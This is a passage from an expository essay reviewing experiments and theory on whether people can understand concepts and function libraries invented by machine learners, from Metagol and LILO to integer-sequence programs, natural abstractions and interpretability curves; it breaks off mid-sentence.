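In December 2016, Muggleton and colleagues asked 43 students to imagine working in a chemical laboratory with unfamiliar substances called "aa", "ab" and so on, and two unfamiliar reactions called "q1" and "q2". The statement q1(ab, ac) meant that reaction q1 turns ab into ac. The students received 21 such observations and ten test results. For five pairs of substances, the results showed that a reaction or chain of reactions from one to the other was exothermic, meaning that it releases energy. For five other pairs, they showed that it was not.

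From this material a logic-based learner called Metagol produced four rules:

- exothermic(X, Y) if q1(X, Z) and q1(Z, Y)
- exothermic(X, Y) if q1(X, Z) and q2(Z, Y)
- exothermic(X, Y) if q2(X, Z) and q2(Z, Y)
- exothermic(X, Y) if q2(X, Z) and q1(Z, Y)

To check the pair ac and an, a student looks for a substance that links them. The observations include q2(ac, ag) and q1(ag, an), so the fourth rule applies and the pair is exothermic. The pair aj and ap is not exothermic, because q1 leads from aj to ap in one step and no two-step chain connects them. Knowledge of real chemistry doesn't help with either pair.

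Twenty-two of the students first tried to work out the rule from the observations and test results. Thirteen wrote something down, and one got it right. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new pairs, and 5.24 after seeing Metagol's rules. A second group of 21 students saw the rules without first trying to find them, and averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

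The rise from 1.76 to 5.24 somewhat overstates what the students learned. Guessing every answer would have given an average of about 3, so many students probably chose "don't know" before they saw the rules. They had also had more practice by the second test. The second group had not had that practice, so its score of 4.33 is a more cautious estimate of what people can do with the rules. That is still above guessing and far above the first group's score with examples alone.

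This experiment is good evidence that people can apply a definition without recognizing a concept in it. The names "q1" and "q2" had no meaning outside the experiment, and unfolding the rules led only to these two names. Muggleton and colleagues conclude that machine explanations can give people abilities they would not acquire even from many examples. But their students had only ten test results, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have learned from a hundred.

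The definition was also about as easy as such a definition can be. It had four rules with two conditions each, and the readers had studied logic and Prolog. It has the same structure as "grandparent", with q1 and q2 in place of "father" and "mother". Even a student who didn't notice this would have practised following two links in a chain when working out who somebody's grandparents are.

The rules also contain no invented intermediate relation, although Metagol can invent them. Suppose "r" holds whenever q1 or q2 does. A pair is then exothermic if r links the first substance to a third and the third to the second. By the measure in the table, this would shorten the definition from 36 symbols to 21. But students would then have had to rely on a machine-invented name, as every reader of a learned library must. Neither experiment tested reliance on such names in a subject that the readers did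 not know.

### Recipes and medicines for aliens

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, asked people to use newly defined concepts in a subject they knew nothing about. They had 900 people, recruited online, recommend either recipes or medicines to aliens. Each question concerned a different alien, so that participants could not reuse what they had learned about the last one. The screen showed observations about the alien, a list of rules, and a dictionary that explained, for example, which foods were grains. Under one sample rule, an alien who is calm, or who is nodding while it is sunny, should get either spices or vegetables with grains.

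Participants did three kinds of task: choosing a food or medicine that fitted the rules, checking one suggested on screen, and, in the hardest kind, working out whether a change in one observation would change the answer.

In two of the six experiments, the rules contained one, three or five new concepts, each a combination of conditions that occurred in more than one rule. In the named version, a separate line defined and named each combination, and the rules used the name. In the unnamed version, the rules spelled out the combination each time. The named version is a small library, and unfolding it gives the unnamed version.

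Each extra concept increased the time participants took to answer correctly by 5.9 seconds for recipes and 6.0 seconds for medicines, averaged over the named and unnamed versions. In separate experiments, an extra line of rules added only about one second. Participants answered faster when the concepts had no names, by 7.9 seconds for recipes and 13.0 seconds for medicines. Neither the number of concepts nor the use of names had a significant effect on accuracy.

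Lage and colleagues had expected names to save time. They suggest that a reader of the unnamed version can find the answer in one long line, while a reader of the named version has to look at both the line that defines the concept and the line that uses it. Separate definitions may also make it harder to scan the rules for the conditions that matter.

The experiment gave readers little chance to benefit from names, because each named concept occurred only twice in the rules and the next question brought a new alien with new rules. The gain from a new function is *n*(*s* − *c*) − *d*, so when *n* = 2 the definition can easily add more than the name saves, for a reader as well as for a machine. Programmers find `map` useful because they learn it once and then see it thousands of times. The experiment measured the effort of learning a concept but little of the benefit of knowing it.

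Other features of the experiments made the task easier than reading a machine's library would be. Lage and colleagues wrote the rules by hand and kept the definitions on the screen. They excluded participants who failed the practice questions, which left 117 of the 300 people in the two experiments on new concepts. The conditions were everyday words such as "sunny" and "calm", so participants understood every part of a concept even though the combination was arbitrary. The finding that accuracy held up therefore applies to people who could already do the task, with at most five definitions in view.

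### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which explanations based on machine-learned rules improved people's performance in some cases and worsened it in others. Participants played a two-player game set on three islands, each with three territories that contained resources. A player won by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The game has the same structure as noughts and crosses, but few players would see that at once.

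A learned strategy for this game has rules at several levels of difficulty. The easiest is to take the third matching resource when a player already holds two. A harder one is to create two such threats at once, since the opponent can block only one. The hardest is to prepare that double threat a turn in advance. When the rules were long, players learned only some of them, and the gaps in their strategy led to mistakes.

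To explain this, the researchers proposed a "cognitive window". It develops Michie's "human window", which contains programs that a person can follow without too much memory or calculation. An explanation must meet two conditions to fall inside the cognitive window.

One condition limits how many possible programs a learner has to choose among. Suppose that there are *m* templates for rules, each with at most *j* conditions, and *p* names of relations to put into them. The number of possible programs with *n* rules is then at most

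*m*<sup>*n*</sup> *p*<sup>(1 + *j*)*n*</sup>

Two templates, two conditions per rule and five relations allow 250 possible rules, and therefore 62,500 possible programs with two rules and nearly four billion with four. According to the theory, people learn by searching through such possibilities, every group of people has a limit beyond which the search fails, and an explanation that exceeds this limit does harm.

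The other condition concerns the effort of using the learned rules, which Ai and colleagues estimate by adding up the symbols a person has to keep in mind at each step. The explanation brings no benefit if following the rules takes at least as much effort as the simplest solution that uses only basic operations.

This is a reasonable account of why long explanations can fail, but it is hard to test. The limit on the search differs between groups, and the formula does not give its value for any of them. If an explanation harms people, one can always conclude that it exceeded their limit. The theory also leaves out the meaning of names. Its measure of effort counts a relation name as one symbol whether it is "father" or "q1", so a library of private symbols would be as easy to use as one written in plain English. The theory therefore cannot explain why students in Osnabrück scored higher with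 familiar words.

### Learning the lower layer first

A library usually has layers, so its readers can start with the simplest functions or with the ones they want to use. Ai and colleagues tested whether the order matters by teaching people merge sort, which sorts a sequence by repeatedly merging shorter sorted sequences.

Participants compared fruits on a balance and arranged them by weight. In one task they operated a machine called the "blue star", which merged two ordered rows of fruit into one. In the other they used the "purple diamond", which sorted an unordered row. Neither name described what the machine did, although ordering things by weight is a familiar idea. The learning system needed five rules to define sorting from its basic actions, but only three once it had learned to merge.

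Ai and colleagues ran their experiment online with 124 people and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to the average. Those who learned to merge before learning to sort were better at sorting than those who learned in the opposite order (*p* = 0.001). About half the participants had also seen explanations of merging, in words and pictures, based on the machine's rules. These explanations had no significant effect on how well people merged or sorted.

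Ai and colleagues had used the cognitive window to predict that the explanations would not improve merging, because the learned rules took no less effort to follow than the simplest solution. The result fits this prediction, but with only about 20 people in each of four groups, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

To identify each participant's sorting method, Ai and colleagues recorded which fruits the person weighed against each other and compared the sequence with those of standard methods. Among people who had learned to merge first, without explanations, the share of attempts that resembled merge sort rose from 2.5% in training to 10% in the final test. Among those who had also seen explanations, it rose only from zero to 2.5%. The largest increase in that group was for quick sort, from 17.5% to 23.8%. Quick sort also divides the problem into parts, but it does this by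 comparing the other items with one chosen item and does not involve merging.

Knowing the lower layer thus helped people with the upper one, which is encouraging for teaching learned libraries. But most participants did not adopt the machine's method. Higher scores can show that people benefited from an abstraction without showing that they use it as its definition describes.

### Explanations written by language models

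In the game and fruit experiments, people wrote the templates that turned learned rules into readable explanations. This takes an expert's time for every new subject. In 2025, Lun Ai led a study with Muggleton and others to test whether language models could do this work instead.

The subject was finding a faulty gate, a kind of connection, in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. A good test divides the possible faults evenly. If any one of eight gates could be faulty, a test that separates them into two groups of four gives one bit of information, while a test that separates one gate from the other seven gives about 0.54 bits. A logic-based learner called Hopper learned to choose such tests by building five relations, each of which used earlier ones:

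- whether all the power that leaves one gate passes through a given point on its way to the light bulb
- how a test at that point divides the gates into two groups
- how large the two groups are
- which division is the most even
- which test produces that division

Hopper produced a small library with five layers. The researchers had a large part in it, because they chose the name of each relation and the operations Hopper could use to define it.

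Two language models then described the code in plain English, and a third combined their descriptions into an explanation. Three models, two of which had written some of the explanations, graded the results. They rated these explanations above the hand-made templates from the game and fruit experiments. For each of three lessons, the researchers checked for technical errors and then picked one of the highest-graded explanations.

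The human trial included 144 people. Forty learned only from practice problems with feedback, 62 also read the models' explanations, and 42 read an expert's short explanations instead. All then chose tests for circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of these tasks.

Among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, those given the expert's explanations did better on circuits than the other two groups. This result comes from an exploratory analysis of small groups, so it needs confirmation. Even these stronger learners did no better with the models' explanations than with practice alone. The grades that language models gave therefore did not predict what people would learn.

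The researchers attribute the failure mainly to length. The expert's explanation for the final lesson tells the reader to choose the test with the most evenly sized groups, then explains how to find it in two more sentences. The models' version lists four strategies with names such as "Circuit Divider", then gives five steps for applying them. By the reasoning behind the cognitive window, reading this version may have taken more effort than solving the problem.

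The explanation chosen for the second lesson may have another fault besides its length. It describes gates that receive power only from the test point, whereas Hopper's relation and the expert's explanation concern gates that send power only through it. In a single chain of gates, both descriptions give the same possibly faulty gates, but in a branching circuit they can differ. Suppose gates 1 and 2 both feed gate 3, which lights the bulb and needs power from both. If the bulb is off, and extra power just after gate 1 turns it on, then gate 1 must be faulty. By the models' explanation, gate 3 could also be faulty, because it receives power from gate 2 as well. Some participants may therefore have done poorly because they followed the text correctly.

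The trial provides little evidence about Hopper's rules themselves, because participants read only explanations of them. An inaccurate or long-winded explanation can fail even if the underlying definitions are clear.

### From four rules to a library

The chemistry experiment gives some reason to believe that people can use a small definition even when they recognize nothing in it. Learned libraries are much harder to read. In all the programs that the students in Osnabrück read, unfolding an invented relation took a single step, whereas DreamCoder's sorting program unfolds through several layers into 32 function calls. If a reader gets each step right 95% of the time and one mistake spoils the answer, the reader will complete four steps correctly about 81% of the time, but 32 steps only about 19% of the time.

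A reader who worked with an invented function for long enough could plausibly come to rely on its name, as programmers use map without unfolding it each time. The benefit of learning to merge before learning to sort gives this some support. But the chemistry experiment took about 20 minutes, and the later ones also taught and tested people within a single session, so they can show how people use a definition they have just met, but not whether its name becomes familiar after weeks of use. Most of the participants were also students or people recruited online. Specialists with a strong reason to learn might do better. A study of chess grandmasters has tested such readers, but it used examples from a neural network instead of written definitions.

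A more direct test would give people enough time to learn a library with several layers and no familiar names at any level. Some of the material already exists. Muggleton and colleagues prepared a version of Hopper's five relations without the meaningful names for their 2025 study, but they gave it only to language models.

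## Whether machines form the concepts that people would form

A library full of meaningless names is hard to read, but the problem is temporary if the names stand for concepts that people would have formed anyway or could easily learn. Once somebody works out what a function does and gives it a good name, later readers can use that name. Better names will help much less if machines form concepts that people would not form and find hard to learn. Programs that a machine wrote without seeing human examples are a good place to look for such concepts.

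### Programs for 78,000 integer sequences

*Alien Coding* (Gauthier, Olšák and Urban, 2023) describes a system that taught itself to write programs for integer sequences. It was given the listed terms of 351,663 sequences, but no human-written programs. The sequences came from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, to which amateur and professional mathematicians contribute lists such as the primes and the Fibonacci numbers. The system's programming language had 14 symbols: the numbers 0, 1 and 2, two variables, five arithmetic operations, a conditional, two kinds of loop, and an operator that searches for numbers that pass a test. Gauthier and colleagues kept the language this small to avoid building in human ideas.

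The system began with random programs and checked whether any produced a sequence in the encyclopedia. For each sequence it solved, it kept the shortest program and the fastest one. A neural network then learned from these examples to translate sequences into programs, and proposed 240 new programs for every sequence in the encyclopedia. After 190 rounds, which took three months on one server, the system had solved 78,118 sequences.

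People still influenced the result. The system could find its own methods, but its targets were sequences that are in the encyclopedia only because someone thought them worth recording.

In two further runs, the system could define macros, its version of abstractions. In one run, each program could define up to ten of its own macros. In the other, all programs shared a single list, and each round added the ten most frequent strings of symbols. Unlike in DreamCoder's method, these strings could start and end anywhere in a program.

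One program, which lists the cubes of palindromes, uses three of the shared macros. The system writes an operation before the things it applies to, so "+ *x* 2" stands for 2 + *x*. One macro is "*x* 2", which yields 2 + *x* after a plus sign and 2 × *x* after a multiplication sign. Another is "1 × × *x* *x*", the number 1 followed by a product whose last factor is missing. Only the third is a complete expression, and it equals 10.

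Incomplete macros such as "*x* 2" are hard to name usefully, but they result from a crude selection rule. A string can be frequent without being a concept, as with "of the", which is among the most frequent strings in English. The incomplete macros are therefore weak evidence of what a better method of abstraction would find.

The macros didn't help the system much either. Each of the two runs added fewer than 2,800 solutions to those of the main run. Gauthier and colleagues call these experiments inconclusive because neither had reached 100 rounds. But they suggest that the system may have less trouble than people with writing everything out in full. If so, a machine may have little need for the named layers that people rely on to read a long program.

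### Twenty-four programs for the primes

The main run had no macros, so any concepts it formed have to be found in the programs themselves. Over time, it produced 24 different programs for the primes. One of the last works like this:

- Start with a whole number *n*.
- For *k* = 2, 3 and so on up to *n* + 1, subtract one from the current value, unless *k* divides that value exactly.
- If the value ends at 0, put *n* + 2 on the list.

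Starting from 3, the value goes to 2, 1 and 0, so 5 is on the list. Starting from 4, the value stays at 4 in the first step, because 2 divides 4. It then goes to 3, 2 and 1, so 6 is not on the list.

Anyone can trace these steps, but it isn't obvious why they produce primes. If *N* is *n* + 2, then as long as the program has subtracted one at every step, the value it tests against *k* is *N* − *k*, and *k* divides *N* − *k* exactly when it divides *N*. The value therefore reaches 0 only if no number from 2 to *N* − 1 divides *N*. The program is doing trial division, the simplest test for primes, in a form that a person would be unlikely to write.

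Twenty-one of the 24 programs look for divisors in one way or another. People usually stop looking at √*N*, because a number that isn't prime must have a divisor no larger than that. The system's language has no square root, so one of the faster programs tries divisors up to about *N*/16 + 4. This is always far enough, because

*N*/16 + 4 − √*N* = (√*N*/4 − 2)<sup>2</sup>

and a square is never negative.

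The three earliest programs essentially accept an odd number *N* if it divides 2<sup>*N* − 1</sup> − 1, rather than looking for divisors. This is Fermat's test, and some numbers pass it without being prime. The smallest is 341, which is 11 × 31. The system kept these programs, so the terms it checked must have stopped before 341. A reader who recognized the output and labelled the function "primes" would have been wrong, just as a reader of DreamCoder's text patterns would have been wrong to write "time".

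Such errors were fairly common. When Gauthier and colleagues tested solutions on 100 further terms of their sequences, about 91% of the shortest programs that finished in time were still right, but only 78% of the fastest ones.

The system also reused its programs for primes without naming them. By round 85, 363 of its programs contained an ordinary version of trial division, written out in full each time. A person would have defined it once and called it "prime". The concept is the same, but a reader has to notice the repeated code to find it.

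### Triangle coding

Here are two functions that the system invented, with the variables renamed and the conditions tidied. The sign // means division with the remainder dropped.

```
f0(n):
    r = n
    for k = 1, 2, ..., 2 + n // 5:
        if k <= r:  r = r - k
    return r

f1(n):
    r = n
    for k = 1, 2, ..., 2 + n // 5:
        if r > 0:  r = r - (k + 1)
    return r
```

For *n* = 7, both loops run three times. The first function subtracts 1, 2 and 3, which leaves 1. The second subtracts 2, 3 and 4, which leaves −2.

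The two functions unpack a pair of numbers that the system has stored as one number. Suppose we list every pair (*a*, *b*) of whole numbers in which *b* is no larger than *a*: (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2), (3, 0), (3, 1) and so on. There is one pair that begins with 0, two that begin with 1, and three that begin with 2. If we number the list from 0, the pair (*a*, *b*) has the number

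*a*(*a* + 1)/2 + *b*

so (3, 1) becomes 6 + 1 = 7. To recover *b*, the first function subtracts 1, 2, 3 and so on until the next subtraction would go below zero. The second function subtracts one more each time and ends at *b* − *a*. From 7 they give *b* = 1 and *b* − *a* = −2, so *a* = 3. Gauthier and colleagues call this "triangle coding", because the pairs form a triangle when each value of *a* has its own row.

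The unusual expression 2 + *n* // 5 sets the number of subtractions. An exact formula would need a square root, so the system again used a simpler expression that is large enough. It tried more than 80 such limits, and some of them were wrong.

The system needed this trick because its language allows only two variables at a time. One sequence in the encyclopedia adds up the fifth powers of a number's proper divisors (all its divisors except itself). A person would use three variables, for the number, the next divisor to try and the running total. The system packs the number and the divisor into one variable and keeps the total in the other. For the number 6, the packed variable runs from 10 to 14, which unpacks to the pairs (4, 0) to (4, 4) and represents the possible divisors 1 to 5. Adding one to the packed variable moves on to the next divisor. Since 1, 2 and 3 divide 6, the program returns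 1 + 32 + 243 = 276. To test a divisor *k*, it checks whether *k* divides the number minus *k*, as the program for the primes does.

Mathematicians already had this concept in the pairing function, which turns two whole numbers into one in such a way that both can be recovered. Georg Cantor described one in the nineteenth century, and triangle coding is the same function with *a* in place of the sum of Cantor's two numbers. Someone who knows pairing functions has a reason to look for a pair in this code, and Gauthier and colleagues mention Cantor's function when they introduce their language. The encyclopedia also contained the two lists of numbers that the system combined, so people had already singled them out. The first function solves a sequence that begins 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, and the system found that solution in the first round. The second function, with its sign reversed, solves another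 sequence, and the system found that solution in the ninth.

Prior knowledge helped the people who worked out the explanation, but their readers don't need it. Someone who has never heard of a pairing function can understand triangle coding from the list of pairs and the formula, so people can easily learn the concept from others. It is harder to know how typical triangle coding is. Gauthier and colleagues could explain in detail only programs they had understood, and we can't tell from those few how many of the 78,118 would be hard to explain.

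### Abstractions for future tasks

Another way to compare machines with people is to give both the same tasks and see which pieces each saves for reuse. In May 2026, Hernandez Cano and colleagues did this with patterns of filled and empty squares on a 10 × 10 grid. Participants built each pattern from six simple shapes, such as a line or a triangle, and seven operations, such as adding one shape to another or reflecting it. They could save any shape they made as a "helper" and use it as a building block in later patterns. The helpers appeared as pictures without names.

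For a set of helpers *H* and a set of solutions *P*, Hernandez Cano and colleagues measure the benefit as

CU(*H*, *P*) = Σ<sub>*h*</sub> |*h*| · occ(*h*, *P*)

where |*h*| is the size of a helper and occ(*h*, *P*) is the number of solutions that use it, leaving out cases in which it is only part of a larger helper. A retrospective learner looks back, as DreamCoder does, and applies this formula to the solutions it has so far. A prospective learner would apply it to the solutions that it expects to need as well, weighted by their probability.

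The first experiment had 14 patterns, each of which extended an earlier one, so people could find useful shapes by looking back at past solutions. The second had 16 patterns in groups of four. All four patterns in a group used the same hidden shape, and every group used the same four recipes: add another shape to the hidden shape, subtract the other shape from it, keep only the overlap, or add the other shape to the hidden shape's inverse. The researchers chose the patterns so that none was a shortcut to another in its group. Someone who noticed the recipes could predict which shape would be useful next before past solutions provided much evidence for it.

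The study compared people with six models:

| Model | What it saved after each pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No library | Nothing | Ran out of computing time at pattern 7 of the first experiment and pattern 9 of the second |
| Greedy | The finished pattern | Failed from pattern 9 of the second experiment |
| Random | A random choice of steps from the solution | Failed on the last four patterns of the first experiment |
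| Retrospective | The parts that most shortened past solutions | Finished both |
| Language model | Helpers that GPT-5.2 wrote as Python functions | Finished both |
| Language model with history | The same, after seeing the earlier patterns | Finished both |

People completed 92.4% of the patterns in the first experiment and 81.9% in the second. With their helpers, they needed an average of 3.9 steps per pattern in the first experiment and 4.5 in the second. The model's shortest solutions would have needed 8.6 and 9.6 steps, respectively, if written only in primitives.

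Hernandez Cano and colleagues then calculated how much each set of helpers would shorten the solutions to all the patterns, including those still to come. In the first experiment, people and the retrospective model both came close to the best possible choice in hindsight. In the second, people again came close, but the retrospective model and both language models did worse. The researchers conclude that people choose abstractions for the tasks they expect.

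The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. The researchers show the gap in a graph but don't state its size. They recruited 30 people for each of two experiments. Their appendix excludes nine of the 60 for not engaging with the task, but the main text reports results for all 30 in each experiment. More importantly, the comparison uses the helpers that participants saved most often. Pooling choices removes many individual mistakes, so the pooled library may be better than the one a typical participant built. The study also has no model that predicts future tasks. People may have done well for a reason other than anticipating those tasks, such as a liking for shapes that look simple, which a language model imitates only roughly.

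Even if people plan ahead and library learners don't, the machine's choices may still be readable. Every helper in this experiment, whoever chose it, was a shape on a small grid that a person could recognize at once. A person who took over the retrospective model's library would have found some of its helpers less useful than their own, but would have understood them.

### Which parts people name

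Researchers can also measure which parts people prefer from the words they use. In *Identifying concept libraries from language about object structure* (2022), Wong, McCarthy and colleagues asked 465 people to write instructions for drawing objects or building towers from blocks. The 2,000 computer-generated objects fell into eight groups, including vehicles, furniture, bridges and castles. Each participant described ten objects from one group.

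Wong and colleagues prepared four libraries for each group. The smallest contained only lines and circles, or single blocks. The next three added progressively larger parts. For example, one library might include a wheel, and another a wheel with an inner ring of holes. The researchers then used a statistical translation model to measure how well the parts in each library predicted the words people used. In most groups, libraries with parts of intermediate size, such as windows and wheels, predicted the words best.

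The researchers compared this result with the cost of each library *L*:

*C*(*L*) = size of *L* + average length of the programs written with *L*

In most groups, the libraries that scored well on Wong and colleagues' measure of compression also predicted people's words well. This supports the idea that compression produces parts similar to the ones people use. But the measure uses the average length of a program, while DreamCoder adds up the lengths of all the programs. With 250 objects in a group, a part that shortens the average program by one symbol improves the score by one point on this measure but by 250 on a total. A system that used the total would therefore add larger and more specialized parts than the ones people named.

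People chose words by purpose as well as shape, so a circle could be a knob on furniture and a wheel on a vehicle. A system given only lines and circles would save space by treating both as the same part. The researchers had also designed the objects to resemble familiar things and had taken the larger parts from the programs that generated the objects. The study shows that people name reusable parts when an object has parts they know, but it doesn't test objects for which they have no words.

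### The natural abstraction hypothesis

If people and machines both prefer reusable parts, they may agree because the world itself comes in such parts. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, set out a general version of this idea in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters for predicting things far away from the system.
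- **Human compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** many different kinds of mind or machine learn roughly the same summaries.

A gear consists of a huge number of moving atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. Similarly, when balls bounce in a box, tiny uncertainties about their positions and speeds grow until those details are useless for prediction, but the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same. Anything that needs to predict the box from a distance has good reason to track these three quantities and ignore the rest.

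The claims can fail separately. Different machines could all learn the same summary of some process, as convergence predicts, even though people have no concept for it. Human compatibility would then fail. This is most likely in an unfamiliar domain, where people have not yet formed any concepts.

People with very similar brains have formed different concepts in similar surroundings, which is a reason to doubt a strong version of the hypothesis. Traditional Pacific navigators, for example, follow a voyage between two islands by picturing a third and tracking its position against the stars. Western anthropologists found this hard to understand, and some thought the third island was a refuge for emergencies, even though that island may not exist. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero. Wentworth answers such objections by arguing that people's interests affect which natural abstractions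 they use but not which ones are available. On this view, a visitor who cared nothing about trees might have no concept of a tree, but would not form a slightly different concept in its place.

This answer makes the hypothesis easier to defend but less reassuring for readers. It allows a machine to use natural abstractions that people have never needed. Even when a summary is only a few numbers, the rule for calculating them may also be long, so the best summary of a cell or an economy might be harder to read off than the angle of a gear.

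Wentworth wrote in 2021 that researchers did not yet have the tools to test the hypothesis. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the work in *Natural Abstractions* (2023). They wrote out proofs for several of its mathematical results but criticized its progress and methods. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of AI safety research, puts the research effort at the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

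### When one concept determines another

The mathematical work is further along. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can guarantee that its concept is a function of another agent's concept, without knowing what that other concept is. The agents, Alice and Bob, both observe two things, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, which might be two batches of 500 rolls of the same die. Each explains the connection between the batches with a latent variable, a quantity in their model that they do not observe directly. Here, the natural choice is the bias of the die.

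The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything that *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> could turn out to be.
- Each agent's latent variable accounts for the whole connection, so that once its value is known, *X*<sub>1</sub> gives no further information about *X*<sub>2</sub>. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation.

Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that Bob's latent variable determines hers if and only if hers also meets a condition called redundancy. This means that one can work out its value from *X*<sub>1</sub> alone, and also from *X*<sub>2</sub> alone. A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The bias of the die comes close to being one, because either batch of 500 rolls gives a good estimate of it.

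Redundancy is enough because Bob's latent variable must carry all the information that the two batches share. If each batch reveals Alice's variable, that variable is part of what they share, so Bob's must contain it. Redundancy is also necessary because Bob could use *X*<sub>1</sub> itself as his latent variable. The assumptions allow this, since *X*<sub>1</sub> has nothing more to add once it is known. Alice's guarantee must cover this case, so *X*<sub>1</sub> must determine her variable, and by the same argument so must *X*<sub>2</sub>.

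The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias can identify that side with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

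Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to find concepts that will survive into later theories. This would also be valuable for machine-invented abstractions, because if a machine's concept is a natural latent, any later human theory that makes the same predictions and accounts for the same connection will contain enough information to recover it.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks for people who face such a concept today. People in an unfamiliar domain usually can't predict as well as the machine, so the first assumption fails. The two sides must also agree on how to divide the world into *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, and some systems have no natural latent. Most importantly, "determines" is a claim about information, not understanding. If Bob uses *X*<sub>1</sub> as his latent variable, he has only the raw data. Under the theorem, Alice's concept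 is a function of that data, but Bob may still have no idea how to calculate it or why it matters. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, a pioneer of research into what neural networks learn, has suggested that as models get stronger, their concepts may match human ones better and then worse. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) graphs how easy models are to interpret against their strength. In this graph, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are harder, because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and rely on confused substitutes. As models approach human performance, their concepts become clear and familiar. Beyond that point, models become harder to interpret again as they move to "still crisp but now quite alien concepts".

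The curve applies only if systems can be ranked on a single scale of strength and human performance is a turning point on that scale. But a system can be far better than people at one task and worse at another, so it may have no single position on the curve. Hubinger also thinks the final fall may reflect the limits of an unaided human reader, and that people could follow the concepts further with help from other AI systems.

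Olah asked people not to take the graph too seriously in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, an online discussion of it. He had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 to convey a vague intuition, based on his experience with image networks, that "may or may not be true". He found that the simplest network for reading handwritten digits is easy to understand, but adding one hidden layer makes it very hard. Larger networks for recognizing photographs become easier to understand again, and InceptionV1 is clearer than the older AlexNet. Olah describes these observations as neither rigorous nor systematic.

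He also lists other explanations for the middle of the curve. The smaller networks may have memorized peculiarities of their training images, or stored more concepts in overlapping mixtures of units. The pattern may also be specific to images. Neel Nanda, another researcher in the field, doubts that it holds for language, where very small models have proved fairly easy to interpret. The title of a later paper on image models, linked in the same discussion, states that scale alone does not improve interpretability.

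All these observations concern models that have not surpassed human performance. When Olah drew the curve, its fall towards alien concepts, the part that matters most here, was an extrapolation. Chess is one of the few domains where it can be tested, because researchers have since extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a network that plays better than any person.

"Alien" may also be too strong a word for the idea. When a reader asked about AlphaGo Zero, a network that plays Go, Olah said that he could only speculate. He expected such networks to have abstractions that are very useful to anyone who absorbs them, but that take more and more effort to understand. On this account, triangle coding would be a concept that takes little effort to learn, and there is no stated point at which the effort becomes too great.

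### Agreement among machines

Wentworth and Olah can both be right. Machines might converge on the same concepts, as Wentworth predicts, and people might lack those concepts, as Olah's curve suggests. Finding the same concepts in different machines is therefore not evidence that people share them.

Machines can easily agree with one another without agreeing with people. If ten copies of Stitch received the three arithmetic programs that share the pattern "three plus the product of two numbers", all ten would extract that pattern. They would agree because they had the same programs and used the same measure, and their agreement would not make the function more familiar to a reader. Different systems do not always agree, even on the same task. Given the same programming exercises, DreamCoder found the "origami" style and EC<sup>2</sup> did not.

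Wentworth and Lorell regard it as established that neural networks converge to a high degree, and they cite two kinds of evidence. First, engineers can merge different networks into one that works. Second, a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposes the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that different networks are coming to represent the world in the same way. Merging is weak support. Wentworth and Lorell's example combines language models adapted for different purposes, and such models often start as copies of the same network, so they may agree because they inherited the same concepts.

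More recently, Goodfire, a company that studies what neural networks learn, argues in *the world inside neural networks* that their internal structure reflects the structure of the world "across models, modalities, and domains". Its examples include how language models represent numbers, days of the week and months, and it cites studies from 2025 and 2026.

These examples are good evidence that networks can form orderly representations of things that are orderly in the world, but weaker evidence that separately trained systems would converge in a domain people don't understand. Language models learn from human text, which already divides time into weeks and months. Two models trained on it could agree with each other and with people because they all learned from the same culture, but no such text exists for an unfamiliar domain.

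The choice of examples matters too. Researchers who look for the days of the week in a network can recognize them when they find them. They would be much more likely to miss a concept that every network shared but no person had.

Agreement among machines would still help readers, because learning an unfamiliar concept takes effort and is worthwhile only if the concept comes up again. If a concept appears in many separately trained systems, someone who has learned it from one can use it to read the others, and the concept is less likely to be an accident of a single training run. But we cannot tell from numbers, days and months whether people could learn an unfamiliar concept, because people had all of these concepts before the networks did.

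## Names and descriptions written by language models

Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) built LILO, a system that invents functions and has a language model write a name and a short description for each one. They proposed this as a remedy for a weakness of DreamCoder, whose libraries they call "not necessarily interpretable" because a reader needs to know both the subject and the lambda calculus, the notation in which DreamCoder writes programs. A language model can describe ten functions in less than half a minute, whereas few experts would have time to explain every function in a machine's library.

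### How LILO works

LILO receives each task as a set of examples with a description in English, such as "if there is vowel replace that with s". It then repeats three steps:

- **Search.** A language model reads the current library, some solved tasks with their programs, and the description of a new task. It proposes up to 16 programs, and LILO runs them to see whether any solves the task. A slower, systematic search like DreamCoder's then looks for programs that the language model missed.
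- **Compression.** Stitch extracts up to ten functions from the solutions and gives them placeholder names such as `fn_42`.
- **Documentation.** A second language model, GPT-3.5, sees the code of one function and up to ten solved tasks that use it. It writes a name and a description, then moves on to the next function, for which it can draw on the names it has already chosen.

The language model doesn't decide which functions go into the library. Grand and colleagues tried having GPT-4 choose them, but only 19% of its proposals were valid code, and the proposals hardly shortened the programs.

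In the text-editing library, Stitch extracted this function:

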